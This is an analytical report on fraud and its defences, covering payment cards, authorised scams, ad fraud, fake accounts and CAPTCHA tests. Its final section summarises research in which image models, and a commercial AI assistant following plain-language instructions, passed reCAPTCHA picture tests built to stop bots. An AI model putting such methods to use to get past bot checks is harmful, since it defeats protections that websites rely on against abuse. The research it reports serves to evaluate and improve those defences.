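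The most likely explanation is displacement, this time to another channel instead of another bank. A chip doesn't protect a purchase in which the customer types in the card number, so someone with stolen numbers can stop making fake cards and shop online instead. But online fraud would also have grown as Americans shopped online more, even if no counterfeiter had switched to it. The totals alone can't separate these two causes, but they do show that a defence can succeed completely against one kind of fraud while most of the overall problem remains.

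Counterfeiting has not come back either, whereas image spam returned years after its decline. A cloned magnetic stripe still fails wherever shops require the chip. In terms of the two-tactic game, chips made one tactic so unrewarding that attackers dropped it, and unlike a machine-learning detector, chips don't need retraining to keep it that way.

### Authentication, and where it stops

The next defence, strong customer authentication, targeted online payments. European law has required it for many electronic payments since 2020, as the European Banking Authority explains. Customers have to prove their identity in two independent ways, for example with a phone and a fingerprint. For an online payment, this produces a code that is valid only for that amount and payee, so a thief can't reuse it elsewhere.

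The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) found that fraud accounted for 0.033% of the value of payments made in 2024 with cards from the European Economic Area (EEA). The rate was 0.007% for in-person payments and 0.091% for remote payments, which are mostly online. Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of payments with it. When the recipient's bank was outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, the overall fraud rate was 17 times the rate for domestic payments.

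Such comparisons are hard to interpret because banks choose which payments to exempt. Among credit transfers, authenticated payments have the higher fraud rate because banks tend to waive authentication for payments that criminals have little use for, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts. If banks also exempt the safer card payments, the twofold gap within the EEA probably understates the benefit of authentication. The 17-fold gap is even harder to interpret, since shops outside the EEA may differ in many other ways.

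In Britain, remote card fraud fell from £506 million in 2018 to £361 million in 2023, then rose to £424 million in 2025. UK Finance blames part of the increase on criminals who trick customers into revealing one-time passcodes. A single passcode may let a criminal add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone. UK Finance says the passcode check has still limited the loss from each theft. The average loss in a remote case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025.

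Australian data allow a cleaner comparison, because the same banks and cardholders deal with both domestic and overseas merchants. *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* (Evans and McGregor, 2026) reports that online and other remote fraud cost 75 cents per $1,000 at Australian merchants in the 2025 financial year and $10.75 at overseas ones. Overseas purchases made up 3% of card spending and 52% of card fraud. Evans and McGregor work for AusPayNet, the payments industry's self-regulatory body, whose fraud rules bind domestic merchants but not foreign ones. In the three types of overseas business with the most fraud, almost none of the fraudulent payments had strong authentication.

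Better defences at home may have pushed fraud abroad in 2024. The domestic rate fell to what was then a record low, while overseas remote fraud rose by 25% and overseas spending by only 15%, according to AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jan - Dec 2024*. In the 2025 financial year, however, the domestic and overseas rates both fell, so fraud prevented at home is evidently not replaced dollar for dollar by fraud abroad.

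Australia's overall fraud rate has risen since 2014. AusPayNet's *Australian Payments Fraud Details and Data 2016* (2016) gives rates of 58.8 cents per $1,000 in 2014 and 66.8 cents in 2015. The rate was 78.8 cents in 2024 and 71.8 cents in the 2025 financial year. Remote fraud grew from 79% of the total in 2015 to 89% in 2024.

### When the customer sends the money

A criminal who can't get past a bank's authentication can persuade the customer to send the money instead. In these authorised payment scams, the account holder logs in from their usual phone and passes every check, so the bank's model receives the expected device, location and fingerprint.

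In the EEA, such manipulation accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Total transfer fraud rose by 24% to €2.5 billion, so these scams must have grown from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion. That is more than the increase in total transfer fraud, so other transfer fraud probably fell slightly.

In Britain, authorised scams cost £576 million in 2025, 19% more than the year before, while card fraud was flat at £595 million. UK Finance separates scams that divert a payment meant for someone else, such as a house buyer's solicitor, from those in which the intended payee is a fraudster. Diversion fell from over half of scam losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. Losses to fraudulent payees rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

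UK Finance attributes this partly to the tools banks have. Before a transfer, a British bank can check whether the payee's name matches the account, which exposes a criminal posing as the victim's solicitor. The check doesn't help someone who believes in a fake investment firm and pays an account in that firm's name. Warnings also often fail because the victim trusts the payee, and the first payments are often too small to look unusual.

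These statistics measure losses and don't identify the criminals, so they don't show that one group moved from card fraud to scams as chips and passcodes blocked its earlier methods. The gang behind an investment scam may never have cloned a card. Still, card fraud and scams are connected. Evans and McGregor found that 94% of the overseas card fraud at advertising services involved recurring payments. They think criminals are using stolen cards and hijacked accounts to pay for scam advertisements. If so, a small card loss can pay for a much larger scam, whose losses are counted in different statistics.

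National figures for 2025 suggest that the growth has continued:

- In Belgium, fraud rose by 35% to €369 million, of which transfers made up €307 million, according to The Brussels Times' *Fraudulent bank transactions cost Belgians €369 million in 2025* (2026).
- In Ireland, it rose by more than a quarter to €180 million, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026).
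- In Austria, it came to €115.4 million, according to the central bank's release, OeNB's *Zahlungsbetrug verursachte im ersten Halbjahr 2026 Schäden von über 50 Millionen Euro* (2026).

One country's losses can change sharply from one half-year to the next, so it is easy to read too much into them. Austria's rose from €45 million in the first half of 2025 to €70 million in the second, then fell to €51 million in the first half of 2026.

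Britain has also required banks to reimburse most victims of authorised scams since 7 October 2024, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025). Victims got back 61% of their losses in 2025, up from 42% in 2020. Their unreimbursed losses therefore rose by only 5% in 2025, from £212 million to £222 million, while gross losses rose by 19%.

UK Finance argues that reimbursement isn't stopping the fraud. It has an interest in saying so, because it represents the banks that pay and wants technology and telecoms companies to share the cost. Losses did rise in the first full year of the reimbursement rule, but many of the scams that victims reported in 2025 began before the rule took effect, and banks may need several years to respond to the new incentive. In the EEA, where customers bear most transfer losses, banks have less money at stake.

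### A steady rate with more victims

Worldwide card spending grew by 66% between 2015 and 2024, while fraud losses grew by 53%, so losses fell as a share of spending. Inflation accounts for some of both increases.

Dividing fraud by the value of payments also hides the number of people affected. The table uses UK Finance's figures for cards. The catch rate here is the value of fraud that banks prevented divided by the value of all attempted fraud.

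| British card fraud | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses, £ million | 618 | 671 | 525 | 551 | 595 |
| Cases, million | 1.82 | 2.62 | 2.82 | 2.69 | 3.78 |
| Average loss per case | £340 | £256 | £186 | £205 | £158 |
| Catch rate by value | 61% | 63% | 65% | 65% | 69% |

British card fraud losses fell from 8.4 pence per £100 of spending in 2016 to 5.7 pence in 2025, but the number of cases doubled. The rise in cases matters even though banks refund almost all victims, because each victim still has to notice the theft, report it and wait for a new card.

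Fraud rates by value and by number can also move in opposite directions within a single payment system. The EBA and ECB compared the growth of fraud in instant euro transfers with the growth of the transfers themselves over three years. The value of fraud grew by 59% and the value of payments by 74%, so the rate by value fell by about 9%. The number of frauds grew by 175% and the number of payments by 98%, so the rate by number rose by about 39%.

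The count also leaves out some losses. The Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Reach $28.65 Billion* (2020) excludes billions of dollars lost through QR codes and payments that customers send from their bank accounts. If criminals move from card fraud to these scams, the card fraud rate falls even if total losses don't.

The EEA's overall rate of 0.002% has the opposite problem, because it covers too much. Credit transfers carry at least forty times as much money as cards, and many are large payments between companies, so even serious losses to consumers barely affect the rate. The card rate by number of payments is more informative, and it has also been fairly steady. It was 0.015% across the EEA in 2024 and, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026), 0.016% in the euro area in the first half of 2025.

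### What machine learning contributed

Robertson says AI tools have given the card industry the best fraud models it has ever had. His newsletter attributes the recent fall in the fraud rate to these tools, along with PINs, chips, encryption and tokenisation (replacing the card number with a stand-in), but it doesn't say how much each contributed.

The British catch rate comes closest to a direct measure of what better detection achieved. If banks had still been stopping only 61% of attempted card fraud in 2025, that year's attempts would have cost about £743 million. The actual loss was £595 million, so nine years of better detection reduced it by about a fifth. This probably overstates what better models achieved, since passcodes, staff and shared intelligence also prevent fraud. Repeated attempts may also inflate the prevented total, since a criminal who tries the same card five times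 may add five amounts to it.

The catch rate can also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that attackers gained ground when losses fell. Losses in British online, telephone and mobile banking fell from £197 million in 2020 to £163 million in 2022 and £104 million in 2025. Over the same years, the share of attempted theft that banks stopped, by value, fell from 67% to 52% before rising to 70%. Attempts had dropped by 40% in 2022, and those that disappeared were probably the easiest to stop, much as botnet takedowns removed the spam that was easiest to filter.

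Australia's figures suggest how well scoring works without other defences. An Australian bank scores its customers' payments both at home and abroad, and has good reason to stop fraud in both. Yet overseas remote fraud ran at about 1% of spending, 14 times the domestic rate. The bank's model has a harder task overseas, because the bank knows less about foreign shops and criminals pick shops with weak checks. But any model has that harder task when other defences are missing. A bank could reduce the 1% by declining more foreign payments, if its customers would tolerate more false positives.

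European rules let payment providers with low fraud rates skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €500 that they judge safe through risk analysis. Providers that skip it are liable for any unauthorised payment. In 2024, the fraud rate was 0.08% to 0.09% for card payments under this exemption, compared with 0.16% to 0.18% for remote card payments that providers had classed as outside the authentication rules. Risk scoring may explain much of the difference, although the exemption is open only to providers that already have little fraud, and the €500 limit excludes the largest thefts.

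Scoring therefore seems to limit fraud steadily everywhere, and without it banks would have to authenticate far more payments or accept far more fraud. But it doesn't explain the large differences. The American gap in 2014, the collapse of counterfeiting and the difference at the Australian border all follow the presence or absence of chips, authentication and enforceable rules. The worldwide fraud rate also rose for six years after 2010, although banks had by then been using neural networks for almost two decades.

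### AI on the criminals' side

UK Finance, the EBA and the ECB do not record whether a criminal used AI. UK Finance sorts authorised scams into eight types by the story the victim believed, and the European figures separate payments the criminal made from payments the victim made. The official totals are therefore only indirect evidence about AI-enabled fraud.

British losses to criminals posing as banks, police or other organisations fell in 2025 to their lowest since 2020, even though cloned voices and faked video ought to help most with impersonation. Losses to fake instructions from a chief executive were the lowest since 2021. Telephone banking fraud halved to £7.9 million, and UK Finance says that voice recognition software still works well there, though customers also use telephone banking less. Criminals who open card accounts in other people's names took £16.1 million, about half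 as much as in 2023. If deepfakes are making these crimes easier, banks have so far more than offset the effect.

The worry about AI applies better to investment and romance scams, which depend on long, persuasive conversations that language models can produce cheaply. Losses from both reached record levels in 2025. But investment scam losses were already £172 million in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. They fell to £108 million in 2023 and then doubled to £221 million in 2025. The average loss per case was about £14,200 in 2021 and £14,900 in 2025, so most of the increase over those four years came from additional victims. AI could have helped criminals reach those victims, but so could more scam advertising on social media, which UK Finance considers a main cause.

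Companies that sell fraud detection make stronger claims. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that criminals use AI to personalise attacks and deepfakes to open accounts, but they don't say how often. BioCatch's data from nine British institutions show a 62% rise in attempted scams in 2025, while confirmed cases across UK Finance's members rose by 7%. Banks may have stopped most of the additional attempts, or BioCatch's software may have flagged more of them. The payment company Adyen also warns about criminals' use of AI, but it reports that fraud losses on its platform fell by 20% in 2025, according to American Banker's *Adyen says friendly fraud, AI pose threats*. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI.

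Another complication in the Nilson Report is that some honest cardholders have begun to let AI agents shop for them. An agent doesn't browse, type or hesitate like the cardholder, so a bank or shop that treats machine-like behaviour as a sign of fraud will have to find other evidence.

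## Industry estimates of advertising fraud and fake accounts

Few advertisers learn that a bot viewed their ad, so most figures on advertising fraud come from companies that sell detection or advertising, or from their trade bodies. Annual estimates range from under $1 billion to more than $60 billion. The main source of figures on fake accounts is the platform that hosts them.

### How a fake view earns money

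Websites sell most display and video ads through automated auctions that run while a page loads. The site offers an ad space through a selling platform, buying platforms bid on behalf of advertisers, and the winner pays for one "impression", or one showing of the ad. Ad exchanges, agencies and verification companies may also take part, and many of them earn more when more impressions are sold.

A fraudster can set up a website and buy bot visits for it. Suppose 1,000 visits cost $4, each bot loads five ads, and advertisers pay the site $2 per 1,000 impressions. The site earns $10, for a profit of $6. If the price of convincing bots rises to $12 per 1,000 visits, the scheme loses money. A phone page with two ads at $1 per 1,000 impressions would earn only $2, so it would lose money even with the $4 bots.

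White Ops and ANA's *2018-2019 Bot Baseline* (2019) uses this reasoning to explain why bots accounted for 3% of mobile display impressions but 14% of mobile web video impressions, for which advertisers pay more. White Ops, now called HUMAN, sells bot detection, and the ANA is the US Association of National Advertisers.

Fraudsters can also forge the offer itself, so that a worthless page appears in the auction as a famous newspaper.

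### How a detector classifies a visit

The Media Rating Council (MRC), which accredits measurement companies, divides invalid traffic into two kinds in its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020). Lists and simple checks can catch "general" invalid traffic, such as a browser that identifies itself as a crawler or an address in a data centre known for bots. "Sophisticated" invalid traffic, which includes hijacked home computers, forged websites and ads stacked invisibly on top of each other, takes more analysis to detect.

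A detector collects the most information when it can run its own code in the visitor's browser and keep changing the challenge. Many ad formats allow only a one-pixel image, which is useful for little more than counting visits and checking lists.

The vendor can flag a bot before the auction or remove the impression from the bill afterwards. The MRC requires the later check and discourages careless use of the earlier one, because a bot's owner can infer from a missing ad that the bot was detected. The owner could then probe the detector much as Lowd and Meek's spammer probed a filter with test messages. Removing impressions later hides the detection from the attacker, but the advertiser must then rely on someone else to deduct them from the bill.

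### The Bot Baseline and the claim that the tide had turned

White Ops and the ANA measured bot fraud four times. White Ops put detection code in the ads of volunteer ANA members, counted the sophisticated bot traffic that the advertisers had paid for, and extrapolated the result to worldwide ad spending. The table also draws on Paladin Capital Group's *The Bot Baseline* for the first study.

| Measurement period | Participants | Impressions | Bots in desktop display | Projected yearly loss |
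|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2014 | 36 | 5.5 billion | 11% | $6.3 billion |
| August–September 2015 | not given | not given | not given | $7.1 billion |
| November–December 2016 | 49 | 10 billion | 9% | $6.5 billion |
| August–September 2018 | 50 | 27 billion | 8% | $5.8 billion |

Spending in the categories covered more than doubled over the series, so the estimated loss per dollar fell by more than half. White Ops and the ANA projected that 2019 would be the first year in which defenders stopped more fraud than got through. They estimated that losses would have reached at least $14 billion without these defenses, which implies that defenders stopped nearly 60% of fraud by value. ANA (2019) announced that the war on ad fraud was succeeding.

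The participants were not typical advertisers, because all of them knew about the risk and 90% used accredited fraud verification. Almost half were new to the study, so the group also changed between rounds. The study did not cover search or social media advertising.

A larger problem is that fewer than half of the impressions White Ops observed could support the most demanding test. White Ops and the ANA say that large botnets block detection code they can't beat. If bots move to ad formats where the code can't run, the measured fraud rate falls even when the true rate doesn't. White Ops had an interest in the result because it sells protection from ad fraud, although a finding that fraud is shrinking doesn't clearly help its business.

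### What ended Methbot and 3ve

Methbot ran fake browsers on rented servers in data centres until December 2016, when White Ops exposed it. 3ve used over a million hijacked devices at a time and interfered with detection code. Security companies, advertising platforms and government agencies dismantled it in late 2018, and US prosecutors charged the alleged operators of both schemes that November.

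Methbot therefore stopped almost two years before the charges. It also stopped before the industry introduced ads.txt in 2017. Ads.txt is a public file where a website lists the companies allowed to sell its advertising space, so buyers can reject forged offers. Exposure was probably enough to stop Methbot because buyers could block its rented IP addresses without losing many real viewers.

3ve was harder to block because its traffic came from real people's computers. It kept running for more than a year after ads.txt was introduced, until a joint operation against its infrastructure ended it.

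Ads.txt may still have reduced other fraud. In the 2018 data, the rate of sophisticated invalid traffic was 2.2 times as high on sites without the file as on sites with it. But careful publishers are more likely to adopt the file, so some of that gap may have existed before they adopted it.

White Ops and the ANA list the arrests among five reasons for the decline in fraud. The arrests can't explain the lower rates in the fourth study, which stopped collecting data on 30 September 2018, before they took place. It is also unclear how much they deterred others. DoubleVerify, a verification company that supplied evidence for the 2021 conviction of Aleksandr Zhukov, describes it in *Key Takeaways from DV’s Response to Adalytics’ March 28 GIVT Report* as one of the only successful convictions of an advertising fraudster. White Ops and the ANA already saw fraud growing in mobile apps and internet-connected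 television, as would be expected if fraudsters were moving there from elsewhere.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The World Federation of Advertisers' *Compendium Of Ad Fraud Knowledge* found published estimates of exposure to ad fraud ranging from 2% to 90%, and concluded that no widely available method could establish the absolute rate. Later estimates of losses also differ, partly because they count different things.

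| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| TAG, an industry body | $0.98 billion, US, 2023 | Invalid display and video traffic left in certified channels |
| White Ops and ANA | $5.8 billion, worldwide, 2019 | Paid-for bots in display and video, outside search and social media |
| Spider Labs, a detection company | $25.3 billion, worldwide, first half of 2026 | Advertising fraud at a rate of 5.58% |
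| Lunio, a detection company | $63 billion a year, worldwide | Clicks, impressions and conversions without "genuine intent" |

The Lunio figure comes from Advanced Television's *$63bn lost to IVT across digital advertising in 2025* (2026). Lunio analysed 2.7 billion paid clicks on platforms including Google and Meta, whose kinds of advertising the Bot Baseline excluded. Testing for "genuine intent" is also much less precise than testing whether a user is human, and could exclude some clicks by real people.

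The rest of the gap comes from differences in the fraud rate and in the spending total it is applied to. The figures in Spider Labs' *Spider AF Report Reveals $25.3B Global First Half Ad Fraud Losses* (2026) imply spending of about $453 billion in six months. DoubleVerify found rates of only 0.5% to 0.9% in North America, according to PPC Land, which would mean losses of about $2 billion to $4 billion on the same spending.

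Spider Labs reports a rising fraud rate and a surge in bots that imitate people, while DoubleVerify's desktop fraud rate in North America fell by 48% in a year. Each company measures its own set of advertisers, so both may be right, but a trend in one company's figures is weak evidence about the whole market. MediaPost's *AI Driving Rising Levels Of Manipulative Ad Fraud* (2026) reports a sharp rise in mobile fraud, which also fits poorly with DoubleVerify's falling rates.

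TAG's low figure is part of an estimate of the industry's savings. TAG's *CROSS-INDUSTRY ANTI-FRAUD EFFORTS SAVED ADVERTISERS $10.8 BILLION IN 2023* multiplies the invalid rate in unprotected channels by the whole American display and video market, then subtracts the invalid traffic remaining in protected channels. CDP Institute's *Anti-Fraud Programs Saved Ad Industry $10.8 Billion in 2023* puts the two amounts at $11.78 billion and $979 million, and reports that over 90% of spending went through certified companies.

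That subtraction leaves out losses in the unprotected channels. If a tenth of spending went through them, those losses would have been nearly $1.2 billion, more than in all the certified channels together. The calculation also assumes that, without the defences, the whole market would have had the same fraud rate as the unprotected channels. Fraudsters may have moved into those channels because the others had defences, which would make that rate too high.

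TAG (2024) reported that invalid traffic had stayed below 1% in certified American channels for four years. That study and TAG's European study (TAG, 2025) each used rates from four verification vendors, so their counts omit bots that the vendors' detectors can't recognise. The low rate therefore doesn't show that defenders have won.

### Known bots and the companies paid to spot them

A bot detector can be tested on visitors already known to be bots. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* (March 2025) does this with records from three web crawlers. The crawlers serve purposes such as research and security, and at least one openly identifies itself as a bot. Adalytics sells advertising audits and competes with the companies it examined.

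Adalytics found that ads for thousands of brands, including the US Navy, had been shown to web crawlers over several years. A tool from the verification company Integral Ad Science (IAS) labelled as human 17% of page visits by bots that identified themselves and 77% of visits by bots that didn't. In some cases the tool recognised the bot, but an ad appeared anyway. PPC Land quotes the computer scientist Laura Edelson as saying that bots that identify themselves are easy to recognise.

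Publishers can block declared bots, and Adalytics found that Reuters and the Arena Group's sites did. The Arena Group told Adalytics that bots made up 25–30% of visits to its pages, and sometimes over 40%. A publisher that serves ads to bots can earn more in the short term, but the Arena Group argued that the publisher would lose advertisers' trust.

DoubleVerify replied that advertisers don't pay for these impressions, because it removes them from the billable count after the ad has appeared. It said that of the 115 examples in Adalytics's report, 62 had no DoubleVerify measurement, 10 were too old to check, and it had correctly identified the bots in the other 43. It also said that over 90% of the examples involved URLScan, a security scanner that does not declare itself to be a bot.

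The Media Rating Council largely sided with the vendors in *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025). Its rules require filtering after an ad appears, and the buying and selling platforms decide whether to act on an earlier warning. The council had not accredited the IAS tool that produced the 17% and 77% figures. But it also says that its audits don't cover billing, the subject of the dispute.

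Adalytics says that some clients' logs and invoices suggest they paid for bot impressions. Those documents are private, and Adalytics makes no claim about the total. AdExchanger also found it unclear whether the affected advertisers had paid. Fortune (2015) had earlier reported that researchers found Google charging for YouTube ads that only bots had viewed.

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics, and on 27 April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland let most of the case proceed. The judge found it plausible that Adalytics's report wrongly implied that DoubleVerify's customers were paying for bots, but doubted parts of the company's case (Tushnet, 2026, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*). At that stage a court asks only whether the allegations could support a claim, so the ruling doesn't settle how well DoubleVerify's filters work.

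Companies that profit from the traffic still do much of the checking. *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost* (Rijo, 2026) describes an exchange that now offers Adalytics audits of the ad supply it earns money from routing. *Google Ads launches Invalid Traffic Overview Card* (Adegbola, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google began showing advertisers how much its own fraud detection and credits had saved them.

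### Facebook's steady share of fake accounts

Meta publishes the number of fake accounts it removes from Facebook and an estimate of the share that remain. The table combines figures from Meta (2026), Meta's evidence to a British parliamentary committee (Meta, 2026) and Social Media Today.

| Quarter of 2025 | Fake accounts removed | Estimated share of users that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| First | about 1.0 billion (calculated) | 3% |
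| Second | 687 million | 4% |
| Third | 692 million | 4% |
| Fourth | 1.1 billion | 5% |

The first removal figure is what remains of a yearly total of 3.5 billion. PPC Land reports that total from an analysis by the VAB, a trade body for television and video companies, which compete with Facebook for advertising. The same analysis gives 6.5 billion removals in 2019, so removals fell by almost half in six years. But Meta's estimate of the fake share stayed at 5% for a long time and has recently moved only between 3% and 5%.

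This could be a real balance, in which Meta removes fake accounts about as fast as people replace them. Most removed accounts must have been active only briefly. Four percent of about 3 billion users is 120 million accounts, and Meta removed about 7.5 million a day in the third quarter. Even if Meta eventually caught every fake, the average one could have been active for only about 16 days. Removals therefore mainly measure how many fake accounts people try to create, and a fall in removals may mean fewer attempts or worse detection.

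The reported share could also have stayed flat because of Meta's method. Suppose 8% of accounts are fake and Meta recognises half of them, so it reports 4%. If the true share rises to 16% but better disguises mean Meta recognises only a quarter, it still reports 4%. Rounding to whole percentages hides smaller changes. The denominator also changed, from monthly users in the early 2025 estimate to daily users in the estimates for the second half of that year.

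Meta's other measurements show that a change in method can affect the figures. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to better training and procedures for reviewers. Meta plans to use AI to measure the prevalence of violating content in its next reports, so later figures may not be comparable.

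Meta says that, of the fake accounts it removed, its systems found 99.9% before any user reported them. This figure doesn't show what share of all fake accounts Meta catches, because it leaves out the accounts that nobody found. Meta also has a reason to prefer a low estimate of the number of fake accounts, since advertisers pay to reach real people.

### When most web traffic is automated

Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* estimates that automated programs generated over 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% in 2024. These programs include search engines, website monitors and AI crawlers as well as attackers. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* attributes 40% of all traffic to "bad bots" and reports that legitimate and malicious automation are hard to tell apart.

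Imperva and HUMAN both sell protection against bots. According to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, HUMAN found that automated traffic grew by 23% in 2025 and human traffic by about 3%. If automated traffic had started at Imperva's estimate of 51% of all traffic, that growth would have raised its share to about 55%. The two companies roughly agree on the trend, but more automated page requests don't necessarily mean more fake ad views or more harm.

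### An equilibrium of measurement

When a card thief evades a bank's fraud model, the bank usually still learns that the transaction was fraudulent because the cardholder complains. People who measure advertising fraud and fake accounts often rely on the same signals as those who filter them, so they can miss the same fakes. Ignoring false positives, the measured rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of fakes that the measurer recognises.

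White Ops and the ANA found vendors offering bot traffic sorted by verification company, with each batch tuned to pass that company's detector as human. The operators of the Kovter malware earned most of their money from their newest million or so infected computers, and sold older ones for cheap campaigns with little verification. A low, steady measured fraud rate could therefore mean that defenders are holding attackers back, or that attackers sell each buyer only the bots its detector misses.

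Those prices are also the best reason not to dismiss the industry's figures. If detectors were useless, nobody would pay extra for newly infected machines. White Ops and the ANA also report that by 2018 realistic bots had become more expensive and open sales had largely moved to private forums and chat apps. This evidence comes from a detection company, but it doesn't depend on the company recognising every bot. It suggests that defenders had made fraud more expensive, whatever the true loss was.

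Undetected fraud also has limits, because bots don't buy the advertised products. An advertiser can find out whether its spending works by comparing sales in places where it does and doesn't advertise, even if it can't tell which viewers were fake. This can expose a largely worthless campaign, but the effect of a 5% fraud rate would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary drop in monthly sales.

To measure smaller rates, an auditor could send known bots through the whole advertising supply chain and then check whether advertisers were invoiced for them. Adalytics had known bots to work with but invoices from only some clients, and the Media Rating Council audits detection but not billing.

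## Experiments that attack tests for telling people from bots

A website can test a visitor it suspects is a bot, which an advertising auditor usually can't do. For more than two decades, researchers have attacked such tests with their own programs and counted how often the programs pass. Programs now pass most of the tests that people find easy. Many websites have responded by dropping the visible test and judging visitors by their accounts and history.

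### A test built on what programs could not do

In November 1999, Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA*, the founding 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, gives this poll as one example of why websites needed a test that people could pass and programs couldn't. Yahoo was already using one of their designs, a distorted word, to keep bots from opening free email accounts in bulk.

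The paper defines a CAPTCHA using three numbers, α, β and η. At least a share α of people must pass with a probability above β. Any program that passes with a probability above η must be usable to solve a hard AI problem, where "hard" means only that no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that it is difficult. Von Ahn and colleagues called this a win-win, because either the test works or the person who breaks it has solved a useful problem. The test's design is public, so the random choice of puzzle is the only thing an attacker doesn't know.

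The test's security comes from the gap between β and η, and repetition can widen that gap. Suppose people solve 90% of puzzles and the best program solves 30%. If the site sets five puzzles and requires at least four correct answers, 92% of people pass, but the program passes only 3% of the time. But halving the gap on a single puzzle roughly quadruples the number of puzzles needed. Against a program that solves 80%, the site would need about 140 puzzles for the same separation, which would take 35 minutes at 15 seconds each. If the program is better than people, repetition increases its advantage.

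Von Ahn and colleagues conceded that many AI researchers expected all the problems used in CAPTCHAs to be solved eventually. They thought websites could cope, because a CAPTCHA has to work only at the moment someone takes it. A site can replace a broken CAPTCHA with one based on another problem, whereas a broken cipher can expose years of old secrets. Replacement works only while designers can find problems that are easy for people but not for programs.

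### From distorted words to picture grids

Tests that ask people to read distorted text were the first to fail. *Video CAPTCHAs*, a paper from Google's research group, cites break rates as high as 60% for the test that protected Microsoft's Hotmail. By 2014, automated tools could read distorted text with over 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023).

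Many sites switched to tests that use photographs. In the picture test of Google's reCAPTCHA v2, visitors have to select every tile that shows a given object, such as a bus. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) report in *Robot Visions* that a program in Sivakorn's earlier work solved 70.78% of these tests in 2016.

Searles and colleagues had 1,400 participants solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds found on popular websites and compared their results with those of the best published attacks.

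| Test | Bots' accuracy | Bots' time, seconds | People's accuracy | People's time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 99.8% | under 1 | 50–84% | 9–15 |
| reCAPTCHA v2, checkbox | 100% | 1.4 | 71–85% | 3–5 |
| reCAPTCHA v2, pictures | 85% | 17.5 | 81% | 15–26 |
| hCaptcha, pictures | 98% | 14.9 | 71–81% | 18–32 |
| Geetest, sliding puzzle piece | 96% | 5.3 | not available | 28–30 |

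By these figures, bots matched or beat people on every test with data for both. But the bot results come from separate papers, so people and programs didn't face the same puzzles. The human figures for text also measure how often participants agreed with each other, and their answers often differed only in capitalization. Ignoring capitals raises average agreement from 65% to 85%. The 71–85% for the checkbox matches the share of participants whom Google let through on a click alone, so it seems to measure how often Google trusted them, not how skilled they were. If so, Google doubted 15–29% of real people enough to show them pictures.

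Making the puzzles harder would have driven more people away. In a follow-up study, 174 of 574 participants gave up before the end, although they were being paid. Solving times also rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about 4 seconds longer than a 25-year-old.

Von Ahn and colleagues hoped that efforts to break these tests would advance AI. There is little sign of that in the latest breaks, which relied on image models that other people had built for general use.

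### Every session passed, but not every puzzle

In the best-known attack on the picture test, *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer adapted a publicly available image model using about 14,000 labelled pictures. They reported solving 100% of reCAPTCHA v2's CAPTCHAs, compared with 68–71% in earlier work.

The 100% is the share of sessions that the program eventually passed, however many puzzles it took. The model's first guess about what a picture showed was right only 82.4% of the time, and in one set of runs it needed an average of 8.38 puzzles per session. Allowing retries reverses the founders' idea of repetition, because the program needs one success among several attempts instead of several in a row. If one correct answer is enough, a program that solves half its puzzles will pass within four attempts 94% of the time.

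When Plesner and colleagues added the cookies and browsing history of a real user with a Google account, the average number of puzzles the program needed fell from 8.38 to 2.71. The images were no easier, so reCAPTCHA must have been using information about the visitor as well as the answers. A human tester needed an average of 3.50 puzzles under the same conditions, but this was only one person, and the difference from the program was not statistically significant.

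The 100% figure also excludes a run in which every attempt came from the same network address. In that run, the program passed about 20 times, then did not pass again in roughly 200 more puzzles. Google could still stop a bot that was good at solving the picture puzzles by tracking how often it returned.

By 2026 an attacker no longer needed to train a model. Sivakorn and Gottlieb used free models on an ordinary laptop, in fresh browsers with no account or history, and passed the test in 92.6% of 500 sessions, although the models solved only 58% of individual puzzles of one type and 43.5% of the other. They also passed using only plain-language instructions to a commercial AI assistant, so an attacker doesn't need to know how to program.

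Some newer puzzles are harder for programs. The best system in *CaptchaAgent* (2026) solved 46.8% of 225 puzzles from 20 families. In *HLL* (2026), several models transcribed text almost perfectly, but most struggled to click icons in a given order or reassemble a scrambled picture. Newer models have overtaken those used in both studies.

This kind of lead can disappear quickly, even without newer models. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports that special training raised one open model's success rate from 39.3% to 84.2%, well above the 56.8% of the general-purpose GPT-5.4. A new puzzle may therefore work only until someone collects examples of it and trains a model on them. The attacker retrains here, as the defender does in spam filtering.

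### A score instead of a puzzle

Google's reCAPTCHA v3 monitors each visit in the background instead of setting a puzzle. It gives the website a score from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably a person), and the site's operators decide what to do with it. By default, visitors pass if they score above 0.5.

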